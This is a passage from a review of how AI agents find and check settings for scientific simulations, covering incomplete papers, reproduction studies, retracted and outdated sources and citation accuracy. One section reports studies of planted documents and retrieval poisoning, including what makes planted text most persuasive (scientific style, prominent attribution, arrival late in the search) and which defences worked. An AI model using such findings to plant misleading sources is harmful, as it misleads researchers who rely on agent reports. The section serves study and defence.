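The cutoff is part of the force field because the developers fit the other parameters using that cutoff. Petković and colleagues counted one set-up as correct although the agent chose a cutoff of 24 Å instead of the typical 12 Å. Such a run is valid, but its forces are not quite the same as in a run at 12 Å.

As a rough estimate, doubling the cutoff from 12 to 24 Å lowers the energy of a small molecule in a zeolite by about 56 K, because it adds the attraction of more distant atoms. This assumes 0.036 oxygen atoms per cubic ångström, σ = 3.5 Å and ε = 100 K. If the program also shifts the formula so that the energy reaches zero at the cutoff, as the 2009 force field requires, the change is about 112 K. The uptake at low pressure is proportional to exp(−E/T), with the energy E in kelvin, so at 300 K it rises by about 20% without the shift and 45%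 with it. That is large enough to change which material looks best if only some of the runs use the longer cutoff.

*Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* describes agents that could write their own tools for choosing and analysing materials, but could not change the simulation settings behind a final result. Three UFF files were locked with digital fingerprints because they also specify how RASPA treats the cutoff.

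A correctly copied value can also be wrong if the new simulation combines it with other values by a different rule. A simulation needs values for every pair of atom types, but most force fields list only values for single types and a rule for combining them. Some average the two σ values, and others take the square root of their product. For σ values of 2.8 and 3.8 Å, the results are 3.30 and 3.26 Å. Because the attraction depends on the sixth power of σ, it is about 7% stronger under the first rule. Other force fields replace the rule with special values for particular pairs, and an agent that copies only the single-atom values misses them.

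The parameters also compensate for one another, because developers adjust sizes, attraction strengths and charges together until the simulation matches measurements or more accurate calculations. A carbon dioxide model with larger charges can match the same data with a weaker Lennard-Jones attraction. If an agent combines the larger charges with the stronger attraction from another model, the molecules attract each other too strongly, even though each value is correct in its own paper.

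Researchers do combine force fields, but usually in established ways. *Multi-Agent Orchestration for High-Throughput Materials Screening on a Leadership-Class System* (2026), for example, describes agents that screen metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals built from metal atoms and organic molecules. The simulations use UFF for the framework, TraPPE for carbon dioxide and nitrogen, TIP4P for water, and a separate program for the framework's charges. An agent can reasonably retrieve such a combination whole, including its cutoff and combining rule.

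A commonly used combination of parameters can still be inaccurate. *Assessing UFF and DFT-tuned Force Fields for Predicting Experimental Isotherms of MOFs* compared UFF with 379 measured uptake curves for four gases in 142 MOFs and found that UFF consistently overestimated uptake. The researchers propose fitting the parameters to DFT calculations for each framework. The fitted values match that framework better but are even less suitable for copying to another.

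## How complete and how correct are the published settings that agents retrieve?

An agent can convert a unit or compare two definitions only if the paper states them. Many papers omit them, and some reported settings and results are wrong.

### Which settings do DFT papers leave out?

In *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows*, Sharma (2026) audited 57 papers on very thin materials whose atoms form a pattern of pentagons. In August 2026 Qwen3-4B, a language model small enough to run on a laptop, read the main text of each paper and recorded whether it reported each of 20 parameters, the value, and the supporting sentence.

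The score uses only the settings someone would need to restart the calculation, and these depend on the program:

| Papers | Required settings |
|---|---|
| All | Name of the program, functional, pseudopotentials, k-point mesh, energy threshold, force threshold, width of the empty space above the sheet |
| Plane-wave programs, such as Quantum ESPRESSO | Also the energy cutoff |
| Programs that build the electrons' waves from atomic orbitals | Also the mesh cutoff and the size of the orbital set |

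The two thresholds determine when the program stops refining the electrons' energy and the atoms' positions. The score is

f = (required settings that the paper reports) / (all required settings)

and a paper counts as reproducible in principle only if f = 1. A plane-wave study that reports seven of its eight settings scores 0.875 and fails.

Small models often invent values, so ordinary software checks every setting that the model says a paper reports. The software accepts a setting only if the sentence the model quotes, or at least six consecutive words of it, appears in the paper. A second rule deletes any number that the paper does not contain. It removed 51 values, 16.4% of those it could test. Some were well-known constants from the model's training, such as the 3.64 Å lattice constant of pentagonal graphene, which the model recorded for papers on other materials. Neither rule catches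 a real sentence that the model attaches to the wrong item. In one case, the model recorded the lattice constant of silicon disulfide as that of pure silicon.

An expert labelled 25 papers by hand, making 201 judgements. When the system recorded a setting as reported, it was right 95.7% of the time (precision), but it found only 67.3% of the settings the papers reported (recall). Only 36.5% of its "not reported" labels were correct, and using a larger graphics card raised this to at most 47.0%.

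By this measure, 19 of the 57 papers (33.3%) reported everything. The true share is probably higher. The audit did not cover supplementary files, where journals often put such details, which may be why 10 of 17 preprints were complete but only 9 of 40 journal articles were. The audit also recorded 12 papers as naming no program, although every paper the expert labelled did name one. Ten of those 12 had no recorded functional, pseudopotentials or cutoff either, so some may not have been DFT studies. The error in the number of complete papers may still be smaller than the error for single settings. The system and the expert disagreed about the completeness of 5 of the 25 labelled papers, but the mistakes went both ways, so the totals differed by only one.

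An agent that retrieves short passages may find even less than the model in this audit, which had the whole text. Sharma's keyword search found only 58.2% of the necessary context, or 71.1% when the passages were twice as long. A phrase such as "40 Ry" can mean either of two cutoffs, depending on a program name that may appear pages away.

A complete list of settings is also not enough to reproduce a calculation, because papers rarely include the final positions of the atoms. Sharma rebuilt the structures from standard pentagonal patterns and recomputed their lattice constants. Across eight comparisons, the results differed from the published values by 2.3% on average. In two other cases, the atoms settled into a different arrangement, so no comparison was possible.

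Missing details greatly hurt agents' performance on AutoMat, a benchmark of 85 claims from computational materials science that specialists considered reproducible (Ziyang Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*). The specialists write that DFT papers do not normally include input files or list every parameter, and that MD papers often leave out the time step, the method of controlling temperature and pressure, or how the system settled before measurement. When agents had to work out the procedure from the paper's text, four of the five set-ups almost never succeeded, the exception being Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. When a claim came with essential code or data, success rates ranged from 37% to 71%. The two groups contain different claims, so the missing details may not explain the whole gap. But in a further test without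 calculations, the agent usually understood the claim and still failed to recover the settings needed to run it.

### Rebuilding one simulation from three descriptions

Lie, Møyner and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Scientific Simulation*, started from a finished simulation, so they could see exactly what a description of it left out. Their agent, running on GPT-5.2, had built a model of an underground oil reservoir in which four corner wells inject water and three inner wells produce oil. The rock has three layers with randomly varying properties, raised into a dome. The agent then wrote three descriptions of the model: a detailed prompt for repeating it, a technical report and a journal-style paragraph. Three new agents each rebuilt the model from one of these texts alone. All three simulations ran and gave plausible flow, and all three differed from the original:

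| Description | What it left open | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt | The order of the random draws | The pattern of rock properties |
| Technical report | Also how the fluids' density depends on pressure | Also how water and oil separate |
| Journal-style paragraph | Also the positions of the inner wells and the exact shape of the dome | Also the flow to each well and the volume of rock |

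The first difference arose because the original agent drew the values layer by layer and the new agent drew them cell by cell. The two agents therefore gave each cell a different value, even though they used the same seed, the number that starts a random sequence. This had little effect on the overall flow because the values vary independently between cells, so the differences average out. It could matter much more in rock with connected channels.

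The second difference arose because the original model kept the simulator's default, which lets fluids compress under pressure. The first agent never treated this as a choice, so it appeared in neither the agent's log of assumptions nor the report. The new agent set the compressibility to zero. The stated densities apply at the surface, at 1 bar, but the reservoir is at about 90 bar. In the original model, the pressure made the oil denser and brought it closer to the density of water, so the two separated slowly. In the rebuilt model, water quickly sank beneath the oil and ran along the bottom layer. The journal-style paragraph wrongly described the densities as constant.

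That paragraph also gave the dome a "30 m top uplift" but no formula. In the original, the base of the reservoir stays flat, so the rock thickens towards the middle. The formula in the detailed prompt implies that the average thickness rises from 50 m to about 69 m. An agent that bent all the layers upwards together would keep the thickness at 50 m and have about 27% less rock. The wells inject one pore volume, the amount of fluid the rock's pores can hold, so they would also inject about 27% less water. The agent in the study chose a different shape, which changed the pore volume.

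Lie and colleagues compare the models mainly through their code and maps of the fluids, so the experiment shows more about the kinds of difference than about their typical size. One agent rebuilt a model from each description once, and a language model, not a person, wrote the descriptions. People have similar trouble, though. In a comparison that Lie and colleagues cite, 18 teams simulated carbon dioxide storage from an unusually detailed specification, and their undocumented choices affected the results at least as much as the documented ones.

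### Open choices in astronomy papers

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, looked for such gaps in 13 astronomy papers from *Nature*, which included analyses of astronomical data as well as simulations. Agents tried to reproduce the papers in two rounds with different models, and a human expert reviewed every retained problem. In 11 of the 13 papers, an agent could not reproduce the published number from the public material without making a choice that the paper left open. Some papers omitted the units of a quantity, the settings of a fitting program or the range of values to search.

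This standard is strict, because one open choice is enough to fall short of it, even if that choice hardly affects the result. Wang and colleagues also warn that some of the problems may come from faulty text extraction or inaccessible supplements, and they do not present the problems as errors in the papers.

They measured the effect of open choices in one further paper, a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. That paper gives the spread of these stars as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or 8,800 light years. The agents identified three open choices: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the region near the galaxy's disc (two), and whether to correct a known offset in the distance measurements (two). They ran all 12 combinations. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (20% below to 31% above the published value), and only one combination matched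 that value.

The paper did give the offset correction, which is +0.02 milliarcseconds. Astronomers work out these distances from parallax, a star's tiny apparent shift as the Earth moves round the Sun. A star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125 milliarcseconds. If the telescope measures 0.105, an agent that omits the correction places the star at 9.5 kiloparsecs. The agents had read the number but did not connect it with the later calculation until the 12 results showed how much it mattered. Some of the gaps that agents find in papers may therefore be information that they read but failed to use.

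Wang and colleagues' own paper has a similar gap. It leaves the model names, model settings and number of runs to be filled in later, so readers cannot tell how current the agents were.

### How often is the published calculation itself questionable?

An agent can detect some errors by repeating the calculation. In *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, Haonan Huang (2026) had agents do this for 111 open-access papers from 2010 to 2024 that used mainly Quantum ESPRESSO. For each paper, a new agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 read the text, decided which results it could reproduce in two to four hours, ran the calculations and compared the numbers. Its instructions did not ask for criticism.

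The agents matched 75.8% of 571 published numbers to within 5%, and the median difference was 0.9%. They also raised 88 substantive concerns about 47 of the papers, or 42%. Huang classed 21 of these concerns as errors in the paper and 20 as biases. In another 14, the agent's own result appeared to be better, and 11 were about missing corrections.

Huang then sorted the concerns by when they first appeared:

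| When the concern appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| While reading | 3 |
| After a failed calculation | 22 |
| After a successful calculation that disagreed with the paper | 49 |
| After a second calculation or cross-check | 14 |

By this count, 85 of the 88 concerns (96.6%) emerged only after the agent had run a calculation. An earlier version of the study reported 97.7%, but Huang found that one of the sessions had never run one.

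One of the three concerns found by reading was a reported binding energy of 142 rydbergs for a gas molecule on a carbon nanotube, over a thousand times the normal size. Most problems are harder to see on the page. One paper reported a plausible 571 meV for the splitting of an energy level in tungsten disulfide, but the agent computed 429 meV and experiments give 400 to 410 meV. The agent's result for a related material, molybdenum disulfide, agreed with the same paper within 2%, so a general fault in the agent's method is unlikely.

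The 96.6% depends heavily on how one separates reading from execution. A keyword program sorted the concerns, and Huang checked a sample by hand. Under the sorting rule, a suspicion that the agent had while reading still counted as a product of execution if only the calculation made it convincing. Huang also gave each concern to a new language model without showing it the first label. These models attributed only 71.6% of the concerns to execution. In all 22 disagreements, they classified the substance of the problem as already present in the agent's reading notes.

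The two sets of labels agreed on 66 of the 88 concerns, or 75%. Both put most concerns in the same category, so they would have agreed on about 70% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, is

κ = (0.750 − 0.701) / (1 − 0.701) = 0.16

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The safe conclusion is that running the calculation exposed or confirmed most of the concerns, while the exact share is uncertain.

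The 42% is also uncertain, because the timing of a concern is no evidence that it is correct. When Huang ran 12 of the papers on two separate computers, the agent raised overlapping kinds of substantive concern in both runs for only five. With the final instructions, the agents raised concerns about 60% of 50 papers, so the rate also depends on the set-up. In a longer critique of one paper about transistors, the agent misinterpreted its own calculation of atomic vibrations, and a reviewer caught the mistake by reading. The 42% is best understood as the share of papers in which this agent found something worth checking, not as an error rate for the literature.

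*Reimagining computational quantum research with AI scientists* (2026) required more agreement before flagging a paper. Agents reproduced 60 papers, and a checking agent looked for cases where several systems, including the best ones, failed the same criterion. It flagged 19 papers, and experts confirmed a problem in 18. The problem could lie in the paper, the task description or the grading criteria, so at most 18 of the 60 papers had a confirmed fault of their own.

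Databases can have these problems too. Lu, Li and Reimers (2025), in *Reproducibility of high-throughput density-functional-theory calculations*, show that different automated workflows produce different band gaps. They recommend computing a property with the same procedure that optimised the structure, and checking the k-point mesh. A published number may also come from too coarse a k-point mesh. Huang may have found an example in another study, in a reference value for manganese telluride, a magnetic material.

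### When an agent fills the gap

An agent that finds no value in a paper must choose one itself or accept the program's default. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could reproduce 30 physics papers, chosen because their methods were described in enough detail to repeat. Some numerical details were still missing, such as the starting point of a calculation or the criterion for convergence. The agents tended to fill these gaps with the most common choice from their training, without working out what suited the paper. The best system, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall, and no system fully reproduced a single paper. Errors in coding the formulas were the most widespread problem, so unstated details explain only some of the failures.

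A default is harder to detect than a guess, because a guessed value appears in the input file, where a reviewer can question it, while a default may not appear there. Lie and colleagues suggest that an agent keep a checklist of the choices that a set-up leaves to the simulator, and either record each default or ask the user to confirm it. Their agent did neither for fluid compressibility.

However, many gaps do not change a paper's conclusion. Every attempt to reproduce the Milky Way paper found its main result, that the old stars crowd towards the centre, even when the size of the region came out wrong. Wang and colleagues say that the gaps do not make the papers' conclusions unreliable. In Huang's study, 90.9% of the 110 papers that could be graded held up at least qualitatively, though the agents had to choose many settings themselves. This figure is somewhat inflated because the agents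 decided which results to attempt and could see the published values as they worked.

Huang's agents also had two short guides to Quantum ESPRESSO commands and pseudopotentials to help with their choices. In a test on 15 papers, the guides and a rule to consult them before giving up reduced the average deviation from the published numbers from 2.2% to 1.3%. The gain is uncertain because the comparison used only 44 numbers without the guides and 47 with them.

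Whether a missing parameter matters depends largely on its kind. Most of the omissions in Sharma's audit were numerical settings, which an agent can choose by running a convergence test. A convergence test does not help when a paper omits the functional, how a fluid's density changes with pressure, or the atomic positions.

A study can also reach a sound conclusion with settings that are not safe to reuse in other calculations. Suppose a low energy cutoff causes an error of 30 meV per atom in each of two forms of the same crystal. The errors nearly cancel when the researchers subtract one energy from the other, so they may still identify the more stable form correctly. The errors do not cancel in this way if an agent uses the same cutoff to calculate the pressure inside the crystal. Pressure depends on how the energy changes with volume, and at a fixed cutoff the number of plane waves also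 changes with volume, which adds an error to the calculated pressure.

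## How do agents handle web sources that are false, retracted, outdated or planted?

A paper can omit a setting or report a wrong one in good faith. An agent that searches the open web also finds unreviewed pages, retracted papers, manuals for old software and text planted to change its answer. Researchers have measured these problems mainly outside simulation, on questions about medicine, finance or general programming. The tests of simulation agents described so far did not include retracted papers or deliberately false pages in the search results, so we can only infer how much damage these would do. Simulation studies provide some direct evidence on manuals for the wrong software version and on unsupported citations.

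### Which sources agents choose

Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The search engines behind these services returned few pages, from about five per query for DeepSeek to 14 for ChatGPT, and favoured different sites. Reddit and YouTube supplied the most results for ChatGPT and Grok but were absent from Claude's. One agent might therefore find a forum thread about a simulation setting that another agent, asked the same question, never sees.

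The agents cited more popular sites than those in the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues treat popularity as a sign of authority, but it is a poor guide to simulation settings, because far more people visit Reddit than the LAMMPS manual. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports that, across 55,936 questions, six AI search engines returned less popular sites than two ordinary search engines. Both findings can be true, because an AI search engine can find less popular pages overall and still cite the more popular ones among them.

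Agents also overlook good sources that they have found. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail* (2026), each of 540 questions depended on a particular paper. With keyword searches, the share of questions that the agent answered wrongly without the paper ever appearing in its results fell from 62% to 12%. Accuracy rose by only 6.85 percentage points, because on at least 264 questions the paper appeared but the agent never opened it and answered wrongly.

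*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 300 tasks, adding one unreliable page to the end of the genuine search results in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could search repeatedly, gave the unsafe answer in 4.6% of cases, while GPT-4.1-mini, which received a single set of results, did so in 90.5%. False information generally misled the agents more than hidden instructions or advertising did. The researchers kept only test cases that had already fooled a small model, so these rates are higher than an average bad page would produce. In a separate sample of ordinary searches, 4.3% of the top results came from content farms or similar sites.

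They also tested several defences. A warning in the prompt did little. A filter, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged the results before the agent saw them, roughly halved the rate of unsafe answers, although it caught only 44.2% of the bad pages. The filter requires extra model calls for every search, and a better-disguised page would be more likely to pass. Making the agent search more also helped. About 74% of GPT-4.1-mini's answers were unsafe when it decided for itself when to stop searching, compared with 49.9% when it had to search three times and 36.7% when it had to search nine times.

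A warning had a much larger effect in *ScamWorld* (2026), a test of agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Warning the agents that "some websites may be scams" and telling them to check before paying raised the detection rate by 25 points. Perhaps a warning works better when it specifies when to check, such as before a payment. In both studies, the models were better at recognising bad sites than at avoiding them. When asked directly, the agents in ScamWorld identified 97% of the scam sites, but they stopped and reported a suspicious site in only 75% of their tasks.

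### When a page contradicts the model's memory

A model often already has a value in memory when it retrieves a different one. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models had answered correctly without help and added a misleading passage. The models switched to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases when the passage was false, and in 29.3% when it was true but applied to a different situation. One older model, OLMo-2-13B, raises the 29.3% average, and the other five ranged from 16% to 26%.

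In simulation, accurate passages that describe a different setup are probably a more common danger than false ones. For example, an agent may take a 2 fs time step from a paper that held the bonds to hydrogen rigid and use it in a simulation where those bonds are flexible.

*ClashEval* (Wu, 2024) found that six models, including GPT-4o, replaced their own correct answer with a wrong one from a passage more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the wrong answer was unrealistic, or when they had assigned a high probability to their own answer.

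There is less direct evidence on how often models reject a correct passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier experiments. In the 2021 experiment, models kept their remembered answer 47% of the time after researchers swapped a name in the passage. In the 2024 one, models followed fluent, convincing passages 96% of the time. Both used passages that contradicted what the models had learned, so the experiments measure how strongly models rely on memory, not how often they reject a correction. But a model that ignores altered passages may also ignore a correct manual. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflict between a passage and the model's memory lowered accuracy even when the instructions told the model to ignore its own beliefs and use only the passage. An agent told to follow a paper's procedure may therefore still enter a value from memory.

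Newer and larger models are not reliably more resistant to misleading context. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true answer 49.6% of the time and the misleading one 40.4%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the true answer 12.9% of the time and the misleading one 81.9%. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were better at learning from examples in their input but worse at resisting misleading ones. Most of this effect came from worked examples, the kind of material that simulation agents rely on when they start from tutorial cases or records of past runs.

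### A worked example: 1 fs or 3 fs?

Suppose an agent is preparing a simulation in which the bonds to hydrogen can vibrate. The model remembers a time step of 1 fs, and a web page recommends 3 fs. Assume that one of the two values is right, that the model's memory is right on 90% of such questions, and that pages of this kind are right 80% of the time. The odds in favour of memory are

(0.9 × 0.2) : (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 : 0.08

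so 1 fs is right with a probability of 69%, and the agent should keep it. If the model's memory were right only 70% of the time, the odds would be 0.14 to 0.24, and the page would be the better choice. Following a page over memory is therefore sensible when the model knows little about the subject. The failures in these studies come from following it too readily.

Now suppose a second page also recommends 3 fs. If its writer reached that value independently, the odds become

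(0.9 × 0.2²) : (0.1 × 0.8²) = 0.036 : 0.064

and 3 fs is now more likely to be right, at 64%. If the writer copied the first page, the second page adds no evidence and 1 fs is still the better choice. An agent that merely counts pages can't distinguish these cases.

In this example 3 fs is wrong, but the run would still finish. A page that recommended 10 fs would do less harm, because the model is more likely to reject an unrealistic value and the simulation would crash if the model accepted it. Wrong values that the model accepts often run without crashing, and only a numerical check will expose them.

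Asking several agents is no substitute for consulting independent sources. *CompMat-Bench* (2026) gave four agents, based on different language models, the same guidance for 94 tasks in computational materials science. At least two agents failed on 14 of the tasks, and on six of those the failing agents wrote the same wrong input. For example, a majority vote would have approved two mistakes that all four agents made. They named two elements in a LAMMPS line that needed one name for each of six atom types, and they left out the correction for the weak attraction between two stacked layers, which the DFT program VASP applies only if the user asks for it.

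### Text planted to change an answer

*PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of deliberate tampering, added five texts per question to a collection of millions, and the system gave the planted answer 90% of the time.

A later study, *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that search for a long time and write a report. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers created documents supporting a false conclusion and put them in the agents' search results, without publishing anything online. They tested two open agent programs with three models each. No report endorsed the false conclusion when the documents were absent, but 54.7% did when one was present. Adding more documents made little difference, with a peak of 61.0% at three. The number mattered more for Google's Gemini Deep Research, which endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document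 and 54% with three.

A document's appearance mattered more than its position in the results. Text in the style of a scientific paper misled the open agents in 61.0% of reports, against 37.5% for text in the style of a social media post. Attributing a document to a prominent institution instead of an obscure one raised the rate from 46.2% to 61.0% for the open agents and from 8% to 54% for Gemini. Preferring authoritative sources is therefore a weak defence if the agent judges authority by appearance.

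Timing mattered most. The rate was 40.5% when the false documents were present from the start and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report, probably because the agent had no time to find contrary evidence. A simulation agent that looks up a missing value as its last step before writing the input file is in a similar position.

Zhu and colleagues tried two defences with one of the agent programs. One was a prompt that told the agent to treat information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other was an additional agent that searched for evidence on each claim in the finished report and corrected it. The table gives the range across the three models:

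| Defence | Reports that endorsed the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Prompt to verify | 37–57% |
| Agent that checks the report | 20–58% |
| Both | 15–62% |

The prompt adds almost no overhead, but the checking agent adds a second round of searches to every report. With the weakest model, both defences together did slightly worse than either alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the checking agent found the false documents again because it searched the same collection. Corroboration can't work if every available source is contaminated. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), simulated agents accepted a fabricated claim about 99% of the time when all ten search results were fabricated.

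The search-enabled models that screened the documents had classified all of them as misleading. As in ScamWorld, models recognise a false source more easily when asked to judge it than when they encounter it in the middle of another task.

### Retracted papers

A private collection of papers, such as DynaMate's 90 articles, is harder for outsiders to tamper with than the web. But it can go out of date, and a journal may retract a paper after the collection's owner has saved a copy.

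Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles in mid-2025. The questions asked for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the article, whether it had been retracted and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five correctly for eight articles. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are marketed for research, did not do so for any article. Depending on the tool, between two and eight of the 15 articles appeared in overviews without a warning. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools search databases whose owners seldom update them.

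*AI misuse of retracted literature* tested three models with questions about 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based its answer on a retracted paper in 74 cases, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek's low number may not mean that it avoids retracted papers, because it was also worse than ChatGPT at finding the paper in question.

Asking a model whether a paper has been retracted is unreliable. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) gave three open-weight models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted papers. The models described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of answers on sound articles, but the reasons the models gave for true retractions were often wrong. For a paper on superconductivity, Gemma 3 mentioned fabricated data, whereas the journal's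 notice concerned the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing.

One cause may be the training data. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched peS2o, a large collection of scientific papers, and found about 48% of the retracted health and biology papers on the researchers' list. For 79% of a sample of 145 of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Later papers do not reliably mention retractions either. Over half of 397 retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction, and none of the 24 such citations the researchers examined mentioned it.

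A retraction does not always mean that a paper's simulation settings are wrong. Journals retract some papers for errors or fabricated data and others for plagiarism or duplicate publication, and the time step in a plagiarised paper may be sound. An agent still has little reason to rely on a retracted paper when others are available.

The obvious defence is to look up every paper in a database of retractions before using it. This costs one query per paper, but none of these studies gave an agent such a tool and measured the improvement. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for comparing systems, based on data from Crossref, a registry of publications, and Retraction Watch, which tracks retractions:

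score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations used as support)

Retractions are so rare that a system that never checks for them would often score about 0.998. The score would therefore barely distinguish systems that check from those that don't, unless the test questions covered topics with many retracted papers.

### Manuals for another version

Successive versions of a manual are almost identical, which makes it hard for embedding search to pick the right one. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, where one function gained a `bias` option in version 2.1. A search for the option's default in version 2.0 ranked the 2.0 page last of seven, and the top pages described the option, which 2.0 does not have.

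The VersionRAG paper compares several methods on 869 questions about 882 versions of software documents. Ordinary embedding search led to correct answers 34% to 58% of the time, depending on the language model, and 40.5% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini. Searching only the pages for the requested version raised that 40.5% to 85.5%. The full VersionRAG system, which also stores a list of the changes between versions, reached 94.4%. Two thirds of the test questions required the system to tell versions apart, so the gain on everyday questions would probably be smaller.

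The filter needs a version label on every passage, which software can often read from file names without using any tokens. Building the list of changes takes a language model about 5,500 tokens per version. The list makes little difference for questions about the contents of a single version. An agent setting up a run mostly asks questions of that kind, so the filter should be enough for that purpose.

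Naming a library's version in the prompt does not ensure that a model writes code that works with it. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 328 problems that asked for Python code for a stated library version. The largest commercial models of the time solved 48% to 51% of them. Returning the error from a failed test to the model typically added 10 to 20 percentage points, but this helps only when a test catches the mistake.

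In simulation, many version errors do cause a failure. The error categories in *MDGYM* (2026), a benchmark of MD agents, include LAMMPS keywords that do not exist in the installed build, which LAMMPS rejects before the first time step. OpenFOAM has two generally incompatible distributions, maintained by separate organisations. Pandey and colleagues asked o1-preview to convert four tutorials from one distribution to the other without documentation for the target. In a chat window, the model converted one of the four without inconsistencies. As part of an agent it did better, though one case still failed to run and another did not converge.

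A setting whose meaning has changed is more dangerous than a missing keyword because the simulation can still run. For example, with the Quantum ESPRESSO lattice code mentioned earlier, an input file written from the wrong manual can run with the crystal in the wrong orientation.

The easiest defence against outdated documentation is to have agents search the files installed with the program, which match its version. For the AutoMat benchmark, Huang and colleagues gave every agent Quantum ESPRESSO 7.5 and the LAMMPS release of 29 August 2024, so each test has one correct set of documentation. The OpenFOAM agent of Xiao and colleagues also used fewer tokens and tool calls when instructed to start from the installed tutorials. However, installed files rarely explain which model suits a particular material.

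### Citations that do not support the statement

A citation lets a user check a setting only if the cited page contains it. Amani and colleagues split chatbot answers into single claims and compared each with the pages the agent had found. For 30% to 46% of all claims, depending on the service and the set-up, the citation directly after the claim supported it. Other claims matched a page cited elsewhere in the answer, and for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% matched a page that the agent had found but not cited. At least 15% to 20% matched none of the pages. Those claims were the least accurate. For ChatGPT, they scored 2.84 out of 5, against 3.47 for claims with a supporting citation directly after them.

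Other studies check only whether a cited page supports the statement attached to it, which gives higher figures. On *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a set of 100 research tasks, the share of citations that passed this check ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). On a later benchmark drawn from real user requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

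*ReportBench* (2025) distinguishes statements that don't match the real source they cite from references that do not exist. Invented references are easy to catch because the link fails, and Amani and colleagues found that only 1% to 2% of cited addresses were invented. Statements that don't match their source take longer to find. For example, an agent could justify a 12 Å cutoff for the Lennard-Jones force by citing a paper that gives that cutoff for a different force field.

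These studies measured the problem but did not test a remedy. The closest test in simulation work is Sharma's audit of DFT papers, where checking numbers against the source text removed about one in six of those it could test. This check takes almost no computer time, but it misses cases where a real sentence is attached to the wrong material. It also requires the full text, which an agent that reads only search summaries does not have.

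## Does retrieval lead to more correct choices than the model's own knowledge?

Even when an agent finds a reliable source for the right version of the program and reads it correctly, the search adds nothing if the model would have chosen the same value from memory, and it does harm if the model would have chosen a better one. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by running the agent with and without the search.

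### What a fair test needs

Three conditions matter most:

- The same model attempts the same tasks with retrieval switched on and off, and nothing else changes. Otherwise a better model, a repair loop or longer instructions may explain the difference.
- The test grades the value that the agent chose. A DFT program usually finishes even with an energy cutoff that is far too low, so a finished run is little evidence of a good choice.
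- The agent cannot look up the reference answer. If the searched collection contains it, the test measures copying.

A model's choices vary between runs, so each version of the agent also needs several attempts. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, lists five points where a search can fail to improve an outcome. The collection may lack the right document, the search may miss it, or the document may rank too low to reach the context window. If it does get there, it may contain too little to act on, or the model may not use it. A final score does not show which of these happened, so a log of what the agent read helps to explain the result.

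The main tests of simulation agents meet only some of these conditions. The table includes DFTBench, the benchmark Hu and colleagues built for their DFT agent.

| Test | Retrieval on and off | Grades the choice | Answer out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFOAMGPT | Yes | No, only the case as a whole | No, the cases were tutorials |
| CFDLLMBench ablation | Yes | Indirectly, through the flow field | Partly, the basic cases vary tutorials |
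| Paimon's LAMMPS scripts | No, the manual was always there | Yes | Yes |
| Huang's guides to Quantum ESPRESSO | Yes | Indirectly, through the computed numbers | No, the agents saw the published numbers |
| DFTBench | No | Yes | Yes |

The CFDLLMBench ablation comes closest, but its requests left the agent few technical choices to make.

### Choosing a cutoff without a convergence test

Each request in DFTBench names one of 68 crystals, its symmetry, the functional and an energy tolerance. The agent chooses the energy cutoff and the k-point mesh. Its choice passes if the resulting energy is within the tolerance of the experts' most precise calculation. The experts also used their 500 processor-hours of convergence tests to find the cheapest settings that meet each tolerance, and Hu and colleagues compare the agent's cost with these:

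relative cost = (E^1.5 × N) for the agent / (E^1.5 × N) for the experts

E is the energy cutoff and N is the number of k-points. The table shows five of the eight models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Its last column covers the 39 materials that need a special setting, such as magnetism, a Hubbard U or a correction for the weak attraction between layers.

| Model | Within 20 meV | Relative cost | Within 1 meV | Relative cost | Special settings correct |
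|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 70.5% | 14.3 | 47.1% | 4.2 | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.6% | 3.8 | 14.9% | 1.2 | 48.7% |
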